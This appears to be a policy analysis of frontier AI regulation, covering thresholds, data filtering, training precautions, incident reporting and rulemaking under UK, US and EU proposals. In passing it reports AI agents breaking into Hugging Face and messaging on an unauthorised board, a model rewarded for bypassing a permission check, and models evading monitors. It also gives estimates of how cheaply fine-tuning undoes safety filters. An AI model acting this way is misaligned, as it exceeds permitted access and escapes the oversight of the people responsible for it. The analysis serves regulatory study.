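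Anthropic is far above SB 53's revenue threshold, but all of these models fall below its compute threshold, and a model has to meet both conditions. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss capable models. McCandlish added that the threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. That claim is hard to assess, since the break-in involved OpenAI's models and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

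Lowering the compute threshold helps only for a while. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. Anthropic's tenfold cut would offset about two years of this progress. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

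backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov's rough guesses are that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that a developer using newer methods could match it with 10²⁶. If that's right, a line at 10²⁶ would have caught Fable when Anthropic trained it, and would only just catch an equivalent model now. A law doesn't need to catch most models, but it does need to catch the most dangerous ones, and the margin seems to be shrinking.

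As chips get cheaper, more ordinary companies can afford to train models above any fixed compute threshold. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, added a minimum training cost of $100 million for this reason. Without a similar provision, a compute threshold could eventually miss an efficient model from a frontier lab while covering an inefficient one from a bank.

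### Revenue and spending

Revenue is easier to check than compute because accountants already do it. A revenue test spares small companies and catches the big commercial developers, but it misses a lab that sells nothing. This is a serious gap, since such a lab could raise billions from investors, keep its models private and work directly towards the superintelligence the law is meant to prevent. A test based on the previous year's revenue also leaves a fast-growing company uncovered for a time. A company could move its research into a separate firm with no sales, although a law can address this by combining the revenue of affiliated companies.

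Spending is a better guide to what a lab is doing, because a spending test can catch a cheap model that came out of expensive research. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent over $100 million developing models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had DeepSeek-R1 in mind. DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million on compute for that model, but much more on the work leading up to it.

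But spending is easier to disguise than revenue. A lab might receive free computing time from an investor, or record research chips as part of its general cloud costs. The law would have to value donated compute at market prices and set rules for shared equipment, and inspectors would need to see more than the published accounts.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger applies when a model can do something dangerous, however cheaply its developer trained it. It would cover small, efficient models that triggers based on compute or money both miss. The US ban bill takes this approach and covers any system with even one banned trait, whatever its size.

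If coverage depends on a model's capabilities, a developer may not learn that the law applies until after the training it was meant to control, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they're hardest to assess. A developer can also avoid coverage by testing badly or not at all, unless another rule requires testing. Capability is therefore a poor way to decide who must take precautions, though it could work well for deciding when a company already under supervision must stop.

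Loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is a possible compromise. Kaplan describes a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss improves with better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit based on loss should go out of date more slowly than one based on compute. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

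### Designation

Under designation, an official decides case by case which models or developers are covered. The EU's AI Office can put a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in the top tier if it considers the risk serious enough. California considered a weaker version for SB 53 but left it out of the final act. If the attorney general had found that smaller developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, they would have had to report this to the legislature, and only a new statute could have extended the law to those developers.

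Designation can cover cases that no formula anticipated, but only if the regulator knows about them. It may never learn of a lab that publishes nothing and rents its chips through a subsidiary. Companies can also lobby against designation or challenge it in court, and a minister could use the power to harass a firm they dislike. Requiring published reasons would help prevent such misuse. The UK draft allows the Home Secretary to designate chip suppliers but not developers, presumably because section 13 already applies to all developers.

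### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that a law on frontier AI should regulate large developers as companies rather than particular models. They suggest covering developers whose annual spending on AI research or on compute passes a threshold. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change quickly.

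The case for regulating companies rather than individual models rests partly on what happened after SB 1047 failed. OpenAI released o1, which did better by spending more time "thinking" about each question, when many people had expected the company's next big advance to be a much larger model. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered. A rule covering OpenAI as a company would have applied to both models without anyone having to work out how much compute went into either.

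Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a valuable training method leak, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. For a law on precursors, the most important example is automated AI research, where many models may work together inside a company that hasn't released any of them. A law that covers the company can deal with the whole operation.

A company-wide rule could burden a large firm's harmless projects along with its risky ones, unless the duties distinguish between them. It would also miss a small firm that made a breakthrough, and efficiency gains would make that more likely. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $11 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. The spending threshold would therefore become less effective over time,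 much as the compute threshold would, though probably more slowly, because frontier companies also pay for many experiments.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that company-level regulation should be the only kind. The most workable combination is probably to impose routine duties on developers above a spending threshold and let the regulator designate small developers who turn out to matter. Training compute would still be useful for deciding when developers should notify the regulator, since it is one of the few things anyone can estimate in advance.

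### Monitoring the suppliers of compute

A regulator that can't find every developer can still monitor the companies that supply their chips. Section 12 of the UK draft applies to anyone who produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available compute in the United Kingdom. The Home Secretary chooses which of them to regulate, and must give reasons and prioritise those with a significant share of the national supply. They must also publish the list and review it at least once a year. Parliament must vote to remove a company from the list, but not to add one.

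A regulated provider must keep a register of who its customers are, how much compute they get and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. The Home Secretary can ask to see the register at any time. The provider's regular returns must state the share of capacity going to each customer that receives more than a set proportion, and any material change in distribution since the last return. Every provider, regulated or not, must report suspected offences.

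The returns could miss large customers because they measure each customer's use as a proportion of the provider's capacity. If the threshold were 5%, a provider with 400 chips would have to report a customer using more than 20, while one with 200,000 chips could leave out a customer using 9,000. A developer could stay out of the returns by renting from the biggest providers or by splitting its work among several. Officials could still find these customers by combining data from the registers, but only if they thought to request it. An absolute threshold, such as a number of chips, would work better.

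The duty to report suspicions resembles British banks' duty to report suspected money laundering. But banks must also investigate their customers, whereas section 12 doesn't require a provider to ask what a customer is doing. SB 1047 would have imposed "know your customer" duties on the operators of computing clusters. The Home Secretary could designate a developer that owns its chips, because it "controls" compute, but a register of outside customers wouldn't cover the developer's own research.

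Scher and colleagues would control the hardware much more tightly by banning any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. This limit would support their proposed training ban, which begins at 10²⁴ operations, much better than their rule that training needs approval from 10²². Running at full theoretical speed, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to reach the ban threshold but only about a week to reach the approval threshold.

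### Work that crosses borders

Under section 38 of the UK draft, activities can be an offence only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. Someone abroad can still commit an offence by directing, causing or materially influencing activities in the UK, and a court can consider who controls the funding, staff, chips and technical goals.

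Suppose an American company trains a model on chips in Norway, while its researchers in London design the model, prepare the data, write the training code and monitor the run. Section 38 probably applies, because much of the technical work takes place in the UK even though none of the computation does. It would also cover the American executives who approved the project. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent, could easily be in a similar position. It's less clear whether the Norwegian data centre would have to report anything under section 12, because it would be serving a UK customer with chips located outside the UK.

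Now suppose the company's researchers are in California and it has only a sales office in London. The company could make its model much better at hacking and sell it to British customers without breaching section 13, which covers development but not sale. The draft's ban on deployment applies only to superintelligence. EU law, by contrast, places duties on developers that market models in the EU. The Home Secretary could still give a British company operating the model an emergency direction under section 29, but only with a reasonable belief that the model's precursor skills had reached or were approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security.

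## What would developers have to do?

Almost all of a developer's duties under the UK draft would apply before and during training, because the draft is meant to prevent certain capabilities from developing at all. US state laws and the EU's AI Act mostly require developers to look for risks and report what they find, so most of the duties they impose apply around release. The US ban bill leaves the detailed duties to the new federal regulator it would create.

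### Before training: screening the data

Section 13 of ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions against material improvements in precursor skills, and names three that the regulations must include. Under one of them, a developer must use "reasonable automated or systematic means" to screen and filter the data it collects before training begins, to reduce material that could help a model improve at a precursor skill. Requiring developers only to reduce this material makes the duty achievable, because nobody could find every hacking tutorial in a collection of several hundred million documents.

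*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest public tests of this idea. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models got all the text and others got a filtered version. The filtering was meant to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon, and the team tested for that knowledge with harmless stand-in questions.

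Their filter searched each document for a list of suspicious terms and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. The strong version of the filter deleted all the rest, 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the weaker version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those it judged harmless, which cut the share deleted there to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

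The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can often guess. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original version of the test. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Anthropic got a weaker result when it removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The model's score on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so its advantage over guessing fell by a third. Scores for code, prose and general knowledge didn't fall significantly. This is a modest effect on a model that knew little about weapons to begin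 with.

More recent work filters single tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were deleted instead, the equivalent was about a 30th of the computing power.

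Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, but even the largest model was far smaller than frontier models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. They also found that small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more data, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

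### How cheaply can someone undo a filter?

This matters most for developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone can then fine-tune the model and nobody can recall it. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually defeat safeguards that developers add after training, such as teaching a model to refuse requests or to "unlearn" a subject. Filtering is more resistant. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with the later safeguards.

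Even with the tenfold increase, the 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the original training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing, assuming they already have suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think data is the main obstacle, and point out that the dataset and tests they borrowed cost over $200,000 to make. Data for hacking is probably much easier to get, because security researchers routinely publish working attacks so that others can fix the flaws.

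In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models on protein sequences instead of text and withheld proteins from viruses. At 3 billion parameters, the filtered model was clearly worse than an unfiltered one at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but almost as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored the lost ability. The most expensive recovery took between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or $47 to $79 of chip time.

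The original training took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual formula, so undoing the filter took between 0.2% and 0.4% of that effort. The effort rose with model size, so it might be greater for a frontier model, but nobody has shown how much greater.

A technique from November 2026 may help. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge of a 1-billion-parameter model as after filtering alone. This is a large improvement, though 20 times $80 is still only $1,600.

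A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can control who fine-tunes its models, so outsiders are less likely to restore a capability it has removed. Someone could still steal the weights, or the company's own staff could restore the capability because customers want it.

### Can a filter remove hacking?

These experiments removed facts about biology, medicine or weapons, and none tried to remove hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, but they don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as toxic language. Hacking fits neither category neatly. The details of a known flaw in a particular web server are precise knowledge, but reading unfamiliar code, spotting its author's wrong assumptions and persisting through failed attempts are general skills that a model can learn from ordinary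 programming data.

Models also learn things that nobody meant their training data to teach. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scraps of French inside English documents. More worryingly, *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, reports that a model trained only on real images that had passed a safety filter still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. Further training on only safe images made such models worse. Images aren't programs, so this is only weak evidence about hacking. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practical settings.

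The reassuring results on useful abilities may not carry over to hacking either. Where filtering did harm, it affected subjects close to the filtered one. Filtering out medicine slightly weakened Rathi and Radford's models in biology, and Anthropic's more aggressive filters mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The subjects closest to hacking are programming and network defence, which are among the most valuable things these models do. Developers would also have to decide whether a report that explains how an attack worked, so that companies can prevent the next one, counts as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this dependence on context among the main difficulties of filtering, along with cost, errors and the many languages on the internet.

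Filtered models can still use information they are given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models used it well. The team notes that this may not matter much for misuse by people, since anyone who can find the passage can read it without help. It does matter under the UK draft, which covers what a system can do independently. An agent that looks up an attack, adapts it and uses it has the precursor skill, even if it didn't learn about the attack in training.

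For the other skills on the UK list, it's hard to know what to filter out. A developer could hardly delete everything about business to make a model worse at acquiring money, or every novel in which people manipulate each other. Filtering looks like a reasonable precaution against weapons knowledge, a weak one against hacking, and barely one against manipulation or making money.

### During training: rewards and transferable skills

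The second precaution in section 13 applies during training. Developers now teach models many practical skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The regulations must include measures to ensure that training doesn't reward behaviour that constitutes a precursor skill or contributes to proficiency in one.

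Developers can easily avoid setting hacking exercises, but it is harder to avoid rewarding hacking by accident. Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program and scores it only on whether the program then passes its tests. If the fastest solution is to bypass a permission check, the model can earn full marks for doing so. To prevent this, the developer would have to inspect what the model did in millions of attempts, which in practice means having another model read the logs.

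Other ordinary training methods could also violate this precaution as worded. A model trained to produce the kind of answer people prefer when comparing two may learn to be convincing as well as correct. A model that practises running an online shop learns to make money, and debugging contributes to proficiency in hacking. The data precaution requires only "reasonable" means, but this one has no such qualifier, so the regulations would have to specify how strong the link to a precursor skill must be.

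Still, for hacking, this precaution could well matter more than filtering. A model that has read about attacks but never practised long technical tasks is likely to be a poor hacker, and developers directly control how much practice it gets. The filtering experiments don't settle this, because they tested what models knew, not what they could do over hundreds of steps.

The third precaution requires developers to identify and manage skills that aren't on the list but "are reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in those that are. The draft doesn't explain what "manage" means. If it means "prevent", developers would have to hold back programming and perhaps general reasoning. Under a milder reading, they would list the neighbouring skills, measure them at intervals during training, and run a hacking test whenever the programming score jumps. This is workable and would catch a problem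 before the end of an expensive training run, but it doesn't settle what the developer must do if the hacking score has gone up too.

### The precautionary assessment

The Home Secretary can't make any of these regulations without first laying a statement before Parliament, called the precautionary assessment. It has to set out:

1. the threat models, including the ways in which developers' work could produce a material improvement in a precursor skill
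2. how each precaution would reduce the risk in the relevant threat model
3. the evidence or reasoning for concluding that the precautions together give "a reasonable degree of assurance"
4. the evidence or reasoning for concluding that they restrict no more than the threat models require

A minister writing about filtering data to prevent hacking might first describe one model that learns to hack from published attacks and another that learns from ordinary code. The minister could then easily explain how filtering helps with published attacks, since a model that sees fewer of them has fewer to copy. But filtering would do almost nothing about hacking learned from ordinary code, so the minister would need to rely on the other two precautions to address it.

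The third part would be difficult. The minister could cite *Deep Ignorance*, but it concerns biology, and researchers from the government's own AI Security Institute helped to show that about $80 of computing can undo similar filtering in protein models. However, the draft accepts "evidence or reasoning", so a plausible argument would be enough where experiments are missing. That is probably unavoidable for a technology this new, but it makes the value of the third part depend on how well its readers can judge such arguments.

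The fourth part protects developers less than it seems to, because it compares the restrictions with threat models that the minister also writes. If the first part describes a broad threat, such as any improvement in general reasoning, the fourth can justify almost any restriction. It does not require the minister to weigh lost medical research or weaker network defences. The proportionality rule in section 13(8) limits only the costs to developers, although the restrictions could also leave other people worse off.

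The assessment also puts the burden of argument on the minister. In a safety case, the developer has to show that its system is safe enough. Under section 13, the minister makes one argument for the whole industry, in a document that needs revisiting at least every six months, and each developer follows the resulting rules. This is cheaper for developers and easier for small ones, but nobody has to explain why the precautions are adequate for any particular model.

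### Internal use

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. This period is especially important for precursors because they can use it to help build their successors. The UK draft addresses this by banning automated AI research, but otherwise places no continuing duties on a company that has finished training a model and started using it.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risks of that use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to, the company must send a new state office a summary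 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

California and Illinois both require developers to send a state agency summaries of their risk assessments of internal models. In Illinois, the summaries go to the emergency management agency every three months by default, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California's go to its Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential. An earlier version of California's bill would have made developers publish the assessments, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

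Confidentiality is defensible, since a detailed account of how a model evades its monitors could help people who want to misuse it. The quarterly schedule is harder to defend. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a state office might not learn about a model's risk assessment until long after the company had put thousands of copies to work.

### Release and afterwards

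At release, the American laws rely on public disclosure. New York requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" making a new frontier model available. Large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Illinois sets the same deadline, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The report can be a section of the "system card" that most large developers already write.

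Nobody has to approve the report, and none of these laws specifies a result that would block a release. In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments brought the Act into line with California's law, and its release requirements no longer include the ban.

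The EU goes further but doesn't require developers to get permission. Its AI Act places general duties on the developers of the most capable models, and a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model, normally before release. They also agree to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that in California, by contrast, the report is mainly for the public.

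| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Goes to the AI Office |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release | Goes to the AI Office, normally by release |
| **Covers internal use?** | Yes, with summaries to the state every three months | Yes, with summaries to the state every three months | Yes, with summaries to the state every three months | Partly: risk assessment starts during development, but mainly for models bound for the EU market |
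| **Requires proof of safety before release?** | No | No | No | No, but signatories must judge the risk acceptable |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. In all three states, the duties in the table apply in full only to large developers.

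The state laws require a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, so a voluntary promise to pause at some level of capability becomes a legal duty once it is in the framework. But the developer chooses the level and can change it later, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects to miss its own threshold can therefore move it, though doing so would be somewhat embarrassing.

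After release, the main duty is to report incidents, but the definitions leave gaps. In New York, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same is true when a developer loses control of a model, unless the episode also fits another part of the definition. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage.

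The Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, since no one was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents did communicate on a message board that the company hadn't authorised, but they did so during a test of hacking, not deception. A company's lawyers could argue for more than 72 hours about whether that amounts to "deceptive techniques" and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A regime aimed at precursors would need a lower bar, since its purpose is to learn about dangerous skills before anyone is hurt. The EU Code is better on this point because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights.

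The UK draft contains no duty to report incidents. It would require the Home Secretary to set up a scheme that encourages people to report their own accidental breaches, but only those who had taken the prescribed measures would benefit. A developer that skipped those measures would therefore have the least reason to report, even if it discovered something as serious as its model being able to break into banks.

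### Prescribing methods or setting outcomes

Regulations under section 13 could tell developers what to do or what to achieve. The data precaution shows the difference. As a method, it might read:

Before training a model, a developer must run every training document through a classifier from the Home Secretary's approved list and delete any that it rates at least 90% likely to teach unauthorised access to computer systems.

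As an outcome, it might read:

> A developer must not use or release a model that breaks into more of the Home Secretary's test networks than the developer's previous model did, even after an evaluator has spent £1,000 fine-tuning it to do so.

With the first version, a developer knows before training starts whether it is complying. An inspector can check the records without understanding much about the model, and a small company can download and use an approved classifier. But a developer can comply fully and still produce a model that excels at hacking, especially if the skill comes mostly from ordinary code.

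An approved method can also turn out to be a bad one. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on sample documents, and a large model following written instructions did best. But when they added it as a second check on their main filter, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filtering, apparently because the sample documents were too unlike real training data. A regulator relying on the first set of results would have ranked the wrong classifier first.

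Prescribing methods can also block better ones. Developers need the unwanted text to use Glarou and Jaggi's technique, which trains the model away from it. A rule requiring developers to delete that text and never use it would ban a method that, in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, was 20 times as hard to undo.

The outcome version avoids these problems by leaving the method to the developer. It would also expose a filter that can be reversed for $80, since the evaluator can try to reverse it. But it depends on a test that can't be gamed and doesn't go out of date, and the cyber range that two OpenAI models beat every time shows how quickly a test can become outdated. The test also comes late, because by the time a model fails, the developer has already spent the money and built a dangerous model.

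ControlAI's draft leans towards prescribing methods. It requires the Home Secretary to "prescribe precautions", and a developer that takes them all complies with section 13 even if its model improves alarmingly, though it might still face a charge of recklessness. The state laws take a third approach, letting each company write its own rules. This suits a fast-moving field but gives the weakest protection against a company that writes lax ones.

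A combination of required practices and outcome tests would probably work best. Basic screening and checks on rewards are cheap enough to require of anyone training a sizeable model, and the regulations could allow any substitute that a developer shows to be at least as effective. Large developers would also have to pass an outcome test at several points during training, so that they don't first discover a failure at the end. The draft bill allows only part of this, because it treats test results as evidence rather than as conclusive. Parliament would have to amend it before failing a test could be a breach in itself.

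## Who writes the detailed rules, and what happens if they are late?

Under ControlAI's draft bill for Britain, the Home Secretary writes almost all the detailed rules. Under the US ban bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which must first be set up, writes them. Until the rules are made, most of the British bill's restrictions on precursors would have no effect, whereas the US bill would require developers of the largest systems to stop work.

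### Why legislators delegate

The UK Parliament passes a few dozen Acts in a typical year, while ministers make well over a thousand sets of regulations. MPs can decide whether the law should restrict AI hacking, but they are badly placed to choose an error rate for a data filter and won't have time to change it six months later. Officials can consult specialists and correct mistakes without a new Act.

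Delegation also lets legislators pass a bill without agreeing on what it will require. That postpones the hardest argument until after the vote, when the public has usually lost interest but the companies still employ their lobbyists. (In the US, the Constitution limits how much Congress can hand over, though courts have rarely enforced the limit.)

### How Parliament checks regulations

Most UK regulations go through the negative procedure. The minister signs the regulations and lays them before Parliament, and they become law on the date they specify unless either House votes to annul them within 40 days. Opponents often can't get a debate, because the government controls most of the Commons' time. The Commons last annulled regulations this way in 1979.

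Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses normally have to approve a draft before the minister can make the regulations. That guarantees a vote, though MPs and peers hardly ever reject a draft. They can't amend the regulations under either procedure, so a member who likes nine of the ten precautions has to accept or reject all ten.

Section 39 of ControlAI's draft applies the negative procedure unless another section provides otherwise. The Home Secretary would need a vote to add a fifth precursor skill, for example. ControlAI presumably wanted a vote on new accelerants too, but the subsection that requires one refers to itself instead of to the power to add them. Read literally, the draft would let a minister extend the ban on accelerants, which carries up to life imprisonment, without a vote. A court might correct such an obvious slip.

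The precautions in section 13 also go through the negative procedure, even though ignoring them is a crime. The Home Secretary would set the maximum fine by the same procedure, and the draft puts no ceiling on it. Parliament would receive the precautionary assessment but wouldn't have to vote on the result. Requiring a vote on at least the first set of precautions would probably delay them by only a few weeks.

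### The UK draft's calendar

The draft has only a few dates, all counted from Royal Assent, when a bill becomes an Act.

| Time after Royal Assent | What happens or falls due | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | The whole Act comes into force | 40 |
| 6 months | Regulations on self-reporting | 23 |
| 6 months | Regulations on whistleblowing | 24 |
| 6 months | Preparedness plans for dangerous systems | 34 |
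| 12 months | The period covered by the first international report ends | 35 |
| No date | Regulations specifying compute, the four precursor skills and automated AI research | 4, 5, 6 |
| No date | Designation of chip suppliers, and the form of their returns | 12 |
| No date | The precautions, and the assessment that must come first | 13 |
| No date | The maximum fine for ignoring the precautions | 20 |

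If the King gave assent on 1 March 2027, the Act would come into force at the end of May, and the regulations and plans with a six-month deadline would be due by 31 August. The preparedness plans must cover what the army, police and intelligence services would do if a precursor skill approached a dangerous level. The government could therefore have to finish these plans before it had specified any precursor skills.

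The Home Secretary could avoid this by having the definitions ready when the Act commences, but the draft doesn't require it. The Interpretation Act 1978 generally lets ministers make regulations between Royal Assent and commencement if an Act needs them to take full effect.

### What would work on the first day?

If the Act came into force before the Home Secretary had made any regulations, the bans on developing, deploying and operating superintelligence would still apply in full, because section 3 defines superintelligence without relying on regulations. Inspectors could enter a lab if the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was developing it. The Home Secretary could also order a company to suspend work or preserve its records.

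Most of the rest would have no effect without the regulations. Nobody could commit the offence of pursuing automated AI research, because an objective counts as an accelerant only if regulations describe it. Nobody could breach section 13, because there would be no precautions to take. Chip suppliers wouldn't have to report even an obvious crime by a customer, because that duty covers suppliers of a precursor resource and compute wouldn't be one yet. Prosecutors also couldn't rely on the presumption that improving a precursor skill creates a substantial risk of superintelligence.

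The most serious gap is in section 29, the power best suited to a sudden jump in capability. It lets the Home Secretary issue emergency directions to a developer that has broken no rules, but it applies only to a "precursor skill", so the Home Secretary couldn't use it against a model that learned to break into banks in the fourth month. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice instead, but only with a reasonable belief that the developer had broken the law or was likely to, and that its work risked contributing to superintelligence.

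Very little of this delay is useful. The Home Secretary has to specify compute, the four skills and automated AI research as precursors, but the draft already defines them, so the first regulations would mostly copy the Act. Parliament could specify them in the Act itself and let the Home Secretary add others later. Only the precautions, the fine and the details of chip suppliers' returns involve real decisions.

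### Offences before protection

The ban on developing superintelligence would apply for up to three months before the self-reporting scheme was due. Suppose a lab discovers in the fourth month that a routine training run has produced something far more powerful than it expected. Reporting it would give prosecutors evidence of reckless development without protecting the lab. The draft doesn't settle whether the later scheme would cover earlier events, so the lab's lawyers would probably advise it to wait for the regulations before reporting.

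An employee who wanted to report the lab would be slightly better off, because the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 already protects workers from retaliation in many cases when they disclose a crime. But an employee who had worked on the training run might also fear prosecution, and the immunity and anonymous reporting channels would come only with the new regulations.

The obvious fix is to make the self-reporting and whistleblowing rules due by month three, so that they take effect when the offences do. The draft would still have no provision for what happens if the Home Secretary misses that date.

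### How American agencies make rules

American agencies have to follow a slower procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from the public, considers them, and publishes a final rule with an explanation. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The White House also reviews important rules, often before both the proposal and the final version are published.

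Companies that dislike a rule can then ask a court to strike it down, for example because the agency ignored a serious objection. Agencies therefore spend a long time answering comments. In a 2009 review of 16 rules, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rules had taken about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen.

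An agency can skip the comment stage if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. A new AI department might try this, but courts interpret the exception narrowly, and a tight deadline is often not enough by itself. Courts also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes in 2024, so a company could more easily challenge the department's interpretation of a phrase like "could lead to" superintelligence.

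### The pause in the US ban bill

According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. By Epoch AI's count, the pause, like the top tier of the EU's AI Act, would have covered about eighteen existing models in May.

The pause has a starting point and a condition for ending, but the summary from Sanders and Casar gives no date for anything in between. Events would run in this order:

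1. The pause starts at once.
2. The government sets up the department and an advisory board of experts.
3. The department becomes fully staffed and makes clear safety rules, which ends the pause.
4. Companies that build or sell advanced AI get a charter from the department.
5. Companies submit a plan before developing a system, and Roll Call reports that they would also need final approval before releasing it to the public.

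The pause is therefore a default rule. It applies automatically under the statute until the department acts, so developers stay paused if the department is late.

Large organisations nearly always have vacancies, so a company and the department could argue about whether the department was "fully staffed" and the pause had therefore ended. An unsympathetic president or Senate could also hold up the appointments. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate didn't confirm its first director until July 2013.

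### Whom does delay hurt?

Delay helps the companies that the UK draft is meant to restrain. A developer that opposes the precautions can ask for another consultation or threaten a lawsuit, and the precautions don't apply during the delay. The public goes without protection in the meantime and may not notice.

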